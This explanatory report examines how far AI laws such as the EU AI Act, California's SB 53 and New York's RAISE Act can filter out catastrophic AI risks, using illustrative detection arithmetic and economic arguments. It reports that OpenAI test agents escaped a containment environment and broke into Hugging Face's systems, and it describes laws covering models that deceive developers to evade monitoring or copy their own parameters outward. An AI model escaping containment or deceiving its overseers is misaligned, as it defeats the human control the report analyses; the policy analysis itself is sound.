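# Can AI regulation filter out the most severe risks?

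## Severe AI risks, and what filtering them would mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) regulation is the set of laws, standards and official powers that governments use to influence how companies build, release and use AI systems. Much of it covers issues such as privacy, discrimination and consumer protection. A newer part addresses the possibility that frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, might contribute to a disaster. Legislators in California, New York and the European Union have written rules of this kind. Specialists disagree about how much such rules can achieve, partly because they have different disasters in mind and partly because they expect the rules to do different things about them.

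### The risks that laws and developers name

The lists of severe risks that governments and developers have drawn up overlap a good deal. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), specifies four: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the same four, which is unsurprising because the company wrote it to meet the European and Californian rules. China's own non-binding guidance is better evidence of agreement. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) found that it includes loss of human control and weapons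 of mass destruction, among them cyber weapons. Manipulation is included less consistently, and California's law, for example, omits it.

With biological and chemical weapons, the fear is that a model will give expertise to people who want to kill but lack the training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, reports that general-purpose models can already provide details about pathogens and expert-level laboratory instructions. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build such a weapon. The tests did not establish that the models would help. An attacker also needs materials and equipment, and Bengio and colleagues find it hard to judge how much those barriers still hold people back.

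The evidence on cyberattacks is firmer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity capability, the first of the company's models to reach that level. Given suitable tools and access, a model at that level can find previously unknown flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-defended systems, without a person directing each step. Two months later OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, which it also rates Critical, to a small group of vetted customers. By OpenAI's own count, reported in CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the model helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the core of the Linux operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. The danger depends partly on who can use such a model, because defenders benefit from the same work. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has begun to release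 fixes for flaws that researchers found with GPT-6 Cyber.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a system. It is the most speculative of these dangers. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for it but were improving in relevant respects, such as working without supervision. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of an environment built to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not permanently lose control of its models, but the incident gives some reason to doubt the earlier judgement. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from it that a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, is not enough alone to contain a highly capable model.

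### Where the law draws the line

An exact legal statement of what counts as catastrophic comes from the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), a law on the developers of frontier models. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's building, storing, using or releasing a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done at least one of the following in that incident:

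- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than such a model, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

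On a plain reading, the clause on cyberattacks covers only attacks that run without meaningful human oversight. A criminal gang that closely directed a model could do billions of dollars in damage and fall outside that clause. By contrast, the European Code of Practice covers large-scale attacks that a model makes significantly easier, whoever directs them.

The words "single incident" matter even more because they exclude disruptive harm, meaning large damage to jobs, markets or institutions that builds up from many lawful uses. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* draws a similar boundary, reserving the company's closest tracking for risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A gradual fall in the demand for junior writers may do great damage, but it leaves time to respond, and no single use of a model causes it,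 so a rule that stops dangerous systems has nothing in particular to stop. The term "systemic risks" can mislead here because Bengio and colleagues apply it to labour-market effects, while in EU law it covers weapons and cyberattacks.

### The points at which a rule can act

A filter is any rule that blocks some AI systems or uses and allows others. It can apply during training, during use inside the company, at release, or when customers use the system.

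During training, regulators can base rules on the amount of computation, which a government can ask about before the model exists, but nobody yet knows for certain what the finished model will be able to do. Training itself is not always safe, and OpenAI now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access.

AI companies usually use their models internally before releasing them. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models, expects that companies will be the first to use the most advanced future systems they build. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that employees often work with versions that lack the training and filters that make a public model refuse harmful requests. These versions may also have permission to alter code or start new training runs. Outsiders can learn about a public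 product from user reports and press coverage, but they learn about internal use only if the company discloses it. Even so, most legal duties begin at release. California's SB 53 is a partial exception, since it requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

A regulator has the most to work with at release, when there is a finished model, a release date, and a company that wants to sell the product. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University explains that, under the EU's Code, developers should go ahead only when they judge every systemic risk acceptable by criteria they set themselves in advance (CSET (2025)). Release is also the last good opportunity to intervene on an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because nobody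 can recall the copies.

After a model is released, rules can require checks on customers. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a proposal by Egan and Heim that companies renting out computing power should verify who their customers are, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. Such checks could stop a malicious user of a model that most people use harmlessly. They intrude on privacy more than checks on training do, because they can involve monitoring individual queries.

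### The arithmetic of a filter

Wherever it acts, a filter has to get several things right in a row, and three rates describe how well it does so. Coverage is the share of dangerous systems that come under a rule at all. The detection rate is the share of covered dangerous systems that testing or reporting identifies as dangerous. The action rate is the share of identified dangerous systems that a regulator stops in time. The share of dangerous systems that gets through is then

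1 − (coverage × detection rate × action rate).

The rates and counts in the examples that follow are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones. *Certified Safe* (2024) explains that drug regulators estimate risk from a century of accumulated data, while no comparable data exist for frontier AI.

Suppose that coverage is 0.7, the detection rate is 0.8 and the action rate is 0.9. Their product is 0.504, so about half of the dangerous systems get through. Even with perfect detection, 37% would get through, mostly because the rule does not cover 30% of the dangerous systems.

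A second illustration isolates detection by assuming that coverage and action are perfect. A regulator reviews 200 releases a year, of which 2 are dangerous. Its tests catch 80% of the dangerous systems and raise a false alarm over 5% of the safe ones. In an average year it flags 1.6 dangerous systems and 9.9 safe ones, so about six of every seven flags are wrong. This ratio results from the rarity of dangerous systems rather than from poor tests. Each false alarm delays a harmless product, and a regulator with so many false alarms will come under pressure to approve systems it has flagged, which would lower the action rate.

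The chance of catching both dangerous systems in a given year is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%, which leaves a 36% chance that at least one passes. Over five years there are ten dangerous systems, and the chance of catching all ten is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The chance that at least one passes in five years is therefore about 89%. If the detection rate rises to 99%, that chance drops to about 10%.

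These results assume that misses are independent, meaning that missing one dangerous system does not make missing the next more likely. Real tests may well share blind spots. In the extreme case, the tests have a 20% chance of missing every dangerous system and an 80% chance of missing none. The chance that any pass in five years is then only 20%, but if one passes, all ten do. The average number that pass is two, whether misses are independent or fully shared.

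A detection rate of 99% would also be hard to achieve. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that a model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts has a 73% chance of giving none in a 313-prompt test. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful answers shows, with 95% confidence, only that the rate of harmful answers is below about one in 174. A model that answers millions of questions could stay below that rate and still give many harmful answers.

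### Lowering a risk and excluding it

A dangerous system that gets through will not always cause a disaster. Suppose, again for illustration, that one in ten does. The table uses that rate to extend the regulator's example over five years, assuming ten dangerous systems in total and independent misses.

| Detection rate | Dangerous systems that pass, on average | Chance that at least one passes | Chance of at least one disaster |
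|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 | 100% | 65% |
| 80% | 2 | 89% | 18% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 10% | 1% |

The filter with 80% detection removes four-fifths of the expected disasters, and few safety rules in any field do as well. It still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance of a catastrophe within five years. A rule can therefore greatly reduce the expected number of disasters without ruling one out, and people who argue about whether regulation "works" are often each relying on only one of these facts.

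Exclusion, even in a loose sense, is far more demanding. To keep the chance that any of the ten dangerous systems gets through to 1%, coverage, detection and action multiplied together would have to reach about 0.999. Regulation could then miss only about one dangerous system in 1,000, whether because the rule didn't cover it, the tests didn't catch it or the regulator didn't act in time.

How much residual risk to accept is a public choice, and no major jurisdiction has made it for AI. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) contrasts this with aviation, where experts agreed on a standard of one failure in a billion. The legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that cost-benefit analysis of AI rules should give extra weight to worst-case outcomes, because conventional risk analysis encourages policymakers to dismiss dangers that seem improbable or are hard to quantify. His argument is stronger for disasters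 that might leave no chance to correct the rules, such as an engineered pandemic or the escape of a system that nobody could shut down. A country can absorb an incident just over California's line of 50 casualties, terrible as it would be, and tighten its rules afterwards, so it is sensible to aim to reduce the expected number of such incidents.

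## How rules change which AI systems get built, released and used

A law can ban a particular use of AI, set conditions for selling a system, let officials examine a model and order it off the market, or require a company to publish what it knows about the dangers. By December 2026, each of these measures was law in at least one jurisdiction. They differ in what they can stop and how early. All of them also work indirectly, by changing the cost of launching a product.

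### Bans on a use

Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These harms differ in kind from an engineered pandemic, but the ban is a useful example because its text is exact and the harms happen often enough for outsiders to see whether it is working.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the ban to Article 5 of the AI Act, which lists the practices the Act forbids outright. According to Noticias RCN's *Sistemas IA que generan o manipulan imágenes sexuales quedan prohibidos*, the ban was prompted by a global outcry at the start of the year, after Elon Musk's chatbot Grok generated intimate images of people without their consent. The ban began to apply about eleven months after the outcry.

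For depictions of adults, the ban covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. It doesn't cover cartoons or edits that only brighten an existing intimate picture. Developers may still build models that can make such images. A company breaks the law when it puts a system on the market, or into service, and the system fails either of two tests.

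The intended-purpose test covers systems meant to make the prohibited material, most obviously nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.

The safeguards test also covers general image and video tools that were never meant to produce prohibited output. A tool fails only if that output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the tool works, without significant technical modification, and the tool lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent the output and correct any misuse that comes to light. Suppose two companies sell photo editors built on the same model. One editor has no filter and will undress a stranger in a photograph whenever a user asks, so it is illegal. The other company has trained its editor to refuse such requests, checks each finished image and acts on complaints. Its editor is probably legal even if a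 determined user occasionally gets a prohibited image out of it.

The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output. The European Union's explanatory recitals are more lenient, accepting safeguards that match the state of the art and prevent the output or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The difference could be large. A filter that blocks 99 of every 100 attempts greatly reduces the likelihood, but on a service that receives a million attempts it lets 10,000 images through. The Irish law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) calls the recitals an important guide for now. The firm expects that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its safeguards are adequate. The European Commission has published draft guidelines and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

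Open-weight models are a harder case. A user who retrains one to remove its refusals may well have made a significant technical modification, in which case the original developer has not failed the test. Under the recitals, which corrections are reasonable also depends partly on how the developer distributed the system, and the recitals mention open-source releases by name.

Businesses that use such a system break the law only if they use it to make the prohibited material. The AI Act's duties do not apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity, so national criminal law has to deal with most of the people who make the images.

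The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. William Fry points out that for small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. A company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined €7 billion, while an app maker with a turnover of €1 million could be fined at most €70,000.

Many of the sellers are small and hard to reach. IBTimes Australia's *Hundreds of Innocent-Looking AI Apps Secretly Hid Sexual Deepfake Tools* reports that in September 2026 the European non-profit AI Forensics found a network of more than 400 apps and websites offering sexual deepfake tools. They were not all on sale at once. The researchers found 27 of the apps live on Google Play that month, with more than 350,000 downloads between them, and Apple later removed 19 from its store. The researchers linked the network to a company registered in Hong Kong.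 At one point the network's operators were registering about 30 new app websites a week.

Removals have not kept such apps out for long. The Tech Transparency Project's *Dangerous by Design* reports that its researchers found more than 100 nudification apps in the Apple and Google stores in January 2026, and that each company then removed more than two dozen. After the researchers returned with a further list, Apple removed 15 more and Google seven. All this happened before the ban applied, so it is not evidence that the ban has failed. But Google Play's own policies already prohibited such content, and that had not been enough to keep the apps out.

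Apps with an innocent purpose may account for more of the problem than apps built to make fake nudes. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores* reports that 109 of 155 face-swap apps could make deepfake nudes, and that people had downloaded the unsafe ones almost 60 million times from Google's store alone. Most of those users may have only wanted a joke picture. Still, a ban that considered only an app's intended purpose would have missed any of these apps whose maker could plausibly claim an innocent one.

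On the day the ban took effect, the Commission sent requests for information to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta under a separate law, the Digital Services Act (The Brussels Times, 2026). The requests do not imply that any of the companies broke the law. The choice of recipients makes sense because an app store can remove dozens of apps at once and has far more to lose in Europe than a developer in Hong Kong.

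Banning what users do would add little protection against severe risks. Releasing a pathogen or attacking a hospital's computers is already a crime, and someone willing to commit mass murder is unlikely to be deterred by the AI Act. The safeguards test is more promising, since legislators could write a similar one for models that help people make weapons, but it would be harder to apply. An official can check in minutes whether a photo app undresses people, and victims keep coming forward when it does. An outbreak might be the first clear sign that a model's safeguards against helping people make biological weapons were inadequate.

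### Conditions on entering the market

A law can also require a product to meet standards before anyone may sell it. The AI Act does this for the systems it calls high-risk, including biometric systems and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices. The maker must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For some products an independent assessor must agree, while for others the maker can do the assessment itself by following official technical standards. Independent assessment is the closest the Act comes to prior approval, and it can stop an unsafe product from reaching the market.

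The European Union has postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2027 for most stand-alone uses, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, because neither the technical standards nor the national authorities were ready. A company that lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can generally keep selling that design without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The rules apply to particular uses of AI, so they do not require anyone to approve a frontier model before its release.

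### Powers over models

A different part of the AI Act covers frontier models, and the EU has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The postponement of the high-risk rules did not delay these enforcement powers, according to the law firm Cooley.

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The AI Act lets evaluators seek access to the source code as well as to the interface that customers use. The Commission can then require the developer to comply with the law, to reduce a serious risk that the evaluation has substantiated, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach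 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

On paper, this power over frontier models is much stronger than any in the American state laws, because officials can stop a model even if its developer considers it safe. Its weakness is that developers do not need the AI Office's permission to release a model, so people will be using the model during the evaluation unless officials act on information they had before the launch. A late restriction still does some good if the model runs on the developer's own computers, but it does much less for an open-weight model.

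The office is also small for the job. The unit that would evaluate models reportedly has 36 staff, who have to keep up with several of the best-funded companies in the world. In the July 2026 Regulation, legislators called on the Commission to give the office enough money and permanent technical experts to do its work within a reasonable time.

The AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August, when it sent formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models. Providers whose models pose systemic risk had to answer more questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act, which include testing models, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and maintaining cybersecurity. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents general-purpose model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects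 companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the Code of Practice or found another way to comply. He describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

The office also runs channels for complaints, whistleblowers and businesses that build products on other companies' models, and it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. These measures should raise the detection rate more than the action rate, which depends on whether the Commission will restrict a popular model when the evidence is worrying but incomplete.

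The July Regulation also widened the office's authority over AI systems built on general-purpose models when the same corporate group develops both. National authorities can ask the office to act against such a system, and it has up to four months to tell them whether it intends to. That is reasonable for most consumer complaints but would be far too long if a system were helping attackers break into hospitals, although the office is free to move faster.

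Officials also rely on companies to tell them when something has gone wrong, and here the AI Act has a gap. It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
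- serious harm to property or the environment.

The list includes only harms that have already occurred, so the definition does not cover a model's escape from its test environment if engineers catch it before it does any damage. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was more than a near miss, but whether it met the definition would depend on how much harm it did, not on what it revealed about the agents. The Code of Practice, which binds only the companies that sign it, partly fills this gap by giving them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including one in which a model copies its own parameters to an outside computer.

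### Disclosure, incident reports and audits

American states have relied mainly on making companies disclose what they are doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine sets of rules and proposals for frontier AI. It finds that all nine share a core in which the developer assesses its models' risks, takes steps to reduce them, and publishes a safety framework describing its approach.

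California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its most extensive requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, though this compute threshold may become less effective as training methods change. These developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

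SB 53 works mainly by turning a company's promises into obligations, and it doesn't let officials forbid a release. If a developer's framework commits it to withholding a model above a certain level of danger and it releases the model anyway, the state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company writes the framework, and it can change its commitments as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. For the smallest company subject to the full duties, $1 million is about 0.2% of annual revenue, so the embarrassment of breaking a public promise is probably the stronger deterrent.

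California's definition of an incident is wider than the EU's in one respect. It includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke the behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. But for loss of control without deception, the law requires a report only if someone has died or suffered bodily injury.

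*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews the law a year after it passed. It describes a division of labour in which companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while public bodies check the companies' claims. It presents the law as a critical first step, largely because the law produces evidence that later laws can use. According to the paper, California still needs more capacity to evaluate models and a way to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the policies should cover. These gaps suggest that California has so far made more progress in having companies design precautions and publish evidence than in checking their claims. Singer and colleagues know the system from the inside,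 and some now have a stake in it, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. A report that arrives within three days, instead of two weeks, might help officials contain an accident as well as understand it. Illinois has gone further on verification with SB 315, which will require outside audits of developers from 2028. Lawmakers in California and New York considered a similar requirement but dropped it, in New York after fierce opposition.

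| Law | Timing | Outside audits | Whistleblower protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audit duty begins in 2028 | Compulsory | Yes |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Enforceable since August 2026 | Not compulsory under the Act | Yes |

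The state laws that have passed are the milder ones. In 2024 the governor of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, and CSIS finds no such requirement in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Laws that follow leading companies' existing practices have passed much more easily. This makes them cheap to comply with but limits how much they can change. Their main effect on a careful developer may be to stop it from quietly lowering its standards.

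Disclosure rules can also cover what a system produces. The AI Act now requires makers of generative systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as technically feasible. Systems already on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marks could make large-scale manipulation somewhat easier to spot, provided that the people behind it use a compliant tool and do not remove them. The rule does not prevent any system from reaching the market.

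### The position of the US federal government

The federal government has tried to limit state regulation of AI while asking AI companies to cooperate. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws and set out ways to withhold federal money from states whose AI laws the government considers onerous. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress pass a national law that would regulate AI lightly and override state rules.

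A month later Anthropic gave restricted access to Mythos, a model that had reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems, and the administration began to reconsider. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order that would require such models to be proven safe before release. The order issued in June instead set up a voluntary scheme through which companies can give the government access to their models before release. It created no licence that a company could be refused. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to such testing by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The testers may well find something dangerous, but the agreement gives them no power to stop the release.

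The government can still restrict access to AI models without a new AI law. On 12 June, it used export controls to block people who are not US citizens from using two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CSIS mentions the directive only briefly, but it is an important exception because it cut off a very large group of users. However, citizenship is a poor guide to whether someone intends harm, and the directive did nothing about dangerous users who are American.

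In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, external auditors and board oversight (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The accord is voluntary, so a company can ignore it without breaking the law.

Michigan and Massachusetts are also considering frontier AI bills, and Michigan's would require outside evaluations. Congress may eventually replace this mixture with a federal statute, which it could model on the state laws. The effect would depend heavily on which state rules the statute overrides. A disclosure rule like California's would extend coverage to developers nationwide, but if it also cancelled the audits in Illinois, it could lower the detection rate for the largest developers.

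### Indirect effects

Most products that a rule keeps off the market never reach a regulator, because the developer works out what compliance would cost and decides not to go ahead. An investor may make the same calculation before a product exists.

Whether a rule filters out the right products depends on how compliance costs and penalties compare. Suppose compliance costs €100,000. A developer who would earn €80,000 from a harmless photo app will drop it. The maker of a nudification app expects a profit of €300,000 on a turnover of €1 million and ignores the rule. The maximum fine under the EU's ban would be €70,000, so the maker would still make €230,000 even if a fine were certain. In this invented but plausible case, the rule removes the harmless app and leaves the harmful one on the market. Withdrawing the harmful app would change the result because it would stop the income, which is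 another reason for regulators to concentrate on the app stores.

The best-known evidence on this effect comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from 2016 to 2019. They found that the law led about a third of the available apps to exit, and that launches of new apps fell by half in the quarters after it took effect. Using an economic model of how users choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them, they estimated that the law reduces both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run.

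The study does not establish whether the apps that left were the harmful ones. Its measure of consumer benefit counts what people get out of using apps but not what they gained in privacy. Some developers may have withdrawn apps that depended on collecting data unlawfully, which was the law's purpose. Others may have decided that an old app with few users was not worth the trouble of complying. The fall in new apps is harder to explain as good filtering, since it would be surprising if half the apps that developers would otherwise have launched had been abusive. Developers also cannot reliably predict which apps will succeed, so some of the missing ones would probably have become popular. A weakness of the comparison is that Google may have made other changes to its store in the same period that account for part of the fall.

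These results apply better to small companies that build on AI models than to the few that train frontier models. A company that has spent billions of dollars training a model is more likely to respond to a safety-report requirement by delaying a launch in one region or leaving out a feature than by abandoning the model. California's revenue threshold spares smaller developers the heaviest duties. In the July 2026 Regulation, EU legislators acknowledged that compliance had been a heavier burden than expected, simplified the paperwork for smaller companies and softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI.

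Such relief means that a rule drives away fewer harmless products, but it can also protect the makers of harmful ones. The lower maximum fine for small companies protects an honest start-up from ruin over a mistake, but also protects a small company that makes a nudification app.

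## The case for stopping dangerous systems before they cause harm

Most of the rules now in force let the company that built a frontier model decide whether to release it. Even the EU, which can order a model off the market, does not require approval before release. Supporters of prior approval think a regulator should decide first for the most dangerous systems. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, an early statement of the case, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) argued that dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and that capabilities spread quickly. They proposed safety standards, reporting to a regulator and possibly licences. Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) make the legal case in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that rules written for one use at a time miss dangers that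 come from the technology itself.

### Why a company takes too little care

A developer that releases a dangerous model bears only part of the resulting harm. Suppose a company can release a model now or first spend $1 billion on three more months of safety work. Releasing it now carries a 1% chance of a disaster that costs the world $500 billion, and the extra work would halve that chance. The company can lose at most its $50 billion in assets, so the work reduces its expected loss by $250 million, much less than the work costs. But the work is well worth doing for society as a whole, because it reduces the total expected loss by $2.5 billion.

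Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality. Making companies liable for the damage shifts some of that cost back to them, and some people prefer this to requiring prior approval. But a company cannot pay out more than it has.

The example leaves out some reasons for companies to be careful. Executives do not want to be responsible for a massacre, and in the worst cases they would be among the victims. But an executive may accept a small chance of dying for a great fortune, while most people exposed to the same risk would get only a somewhat better product.

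Competition makes this worse, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. If the rival's model is just as dangerous, the first company's waiting hardly makes the public safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this race to the bottom "very real". He also thinks companies can raise each other's standards. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That is plausible, though it probably works best for practices that are cheap and visible to recruits.

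Companies do sometimes hold back voluntarily. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models by the end of November 2026. Such pauses are the best evidence against the argument from competition. However, Grande (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* that the leaders of both Anthropic and OpenAI cited their own voluntary pauses while asking for stricter rules.

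Anthropic is introducing a wait between finishing an advanced model and using it in research on its successors. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that the voluntary wait is 14 days, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. This difference is consistent with a company that fears losing ground and would accept a long wait only if its rivals had to accept it too. The shorter period may also just be a first trial.

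The case for stopping dangerous systems early is strongest when the harm can't be undone. A court can make a company pay for a ruined data centre, but compensation can't bring back people who have died, and nobody can recall a pathogen or an open-weight model once it has been released. Delaying a model by mistake usually does less harm because the company can release it a few months later, although a patient may die before the model can help find a drug they need. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a supporting result by Acemoglu and Lensman that it can be best to adopt a transformative technology later when its benefits and harms are both large and the harms are irreversible.

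If all this is right, companies left to themselves will take too little care, and penalties imposed after harm occurs will not fully correct that. Supporters conclude that someone outside the company must be able to stop a system before it causes harm. That conclusion also assumes that the outsider can recognise a dangerous system and will act to stop it.

### What prevention would be worth

Jones mainly asks how much people alive today should be willing to spend to reduce the risk that AI kills everyone. He starts from the value US government agencies put on a life when setting safety policy, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person (about $85,000).

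Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by limiting their economic activity, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He uses the figure to show that societies already make large sacrifices for risks of this size, though he does not claim that 4% was the right amount.

His model turns the comparison into a figure for AI. The baseline inputs are:

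- a 1% chance of extinction if nobody spends anything to prevent it, arising once, about ten years from now;
- half of that risk is avoidable, and no amount of money can remove the other half;
- spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part;
- the rest of an average American's life is worth about 180 years of average consumption, and the future is discounted at roughly 1% a year;
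- the welfare of future generations counts for nothing.

With these inputs, if the country spends a share *s* of its GDP every year for ten years, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^(10*s*).

The best share of GDP to spend each year comes out at 15.8%. Ten years at that rate add up to about 1.6 years of GDP and reduce the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Spending this much to reduce the risk by a third of a percentage point can be worthwhile because everyone's lives are at stake. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, the best share falls to 8.3%. When Jones drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the average best share was above 8%, and spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile in most cases.

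A 1% risk is low by the standards of the field. In a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. Those answers are opinions, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against. Even so, Jones's figures far exceed present spending. One per cent of US GDP is about $850 per person per year. A draft bill in the House of Representatives implies a budget of roughly $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests frontier models. That is about 30 cents per person, though the country also spends money on AI safety outside CAISI.

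The calculation puts a value on reducing the risk but does not show that regulation would reduce it. How much a given sum would achieve is a guess, so Jones tries values from 0% to 99% for the share of the avoidable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove. By his formula, if that share is less than about 15% and the other inputs stay the same, the best amount to spend is nothing. An expensive licensing system that failed to spot dangerous models would be at the low end of that range. The same money might do more good if spent on research into controlling AI systems, or on vaccines.

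### Whether officials may block a release

OpenAI and Anthropic each published plans for a federal law in June 2026, eight days apart. Both want compulsory tests of the most capable models, but they disagree about what should happen when a model does badly on them.

Under OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, CAISI would evaluate these models before public release, once it had the staff and expertise. It would recommend safeguards, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

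Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) is a clause-by-clause commentary on OpenAI's plan of the same name. She thinks combining disclosure with later liability is workable for most of the plan, but considers it the weakest part of the design for catastrophes, because neither stops a release that the evaluator warned against. She also criticises the deadline after which companies automatically get permission to release, because the evaluation requirement would constrain them least when CAISI was busiest. If companies submitted 40 models and major updates a year and CAISI had the staff to evaluate 30, a quarter would be released without a completed evaluation. Unless CAISI happened to evaluate the dangerous ones first, the detection rate could not exceed 75%, however good the tests were. Khan suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission.

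OpenAI withholds the power to block because it does not want a single institution to decide what may be released, an aim Khan accepts as legitimate. Even without that power, a published warning would have some force, since a company that ignored one and then caused a disaster would have a very hard time in court. That should deter a company with a lot to lose, but it would do less to deter one that sincerely believed the evaluator was wrong.

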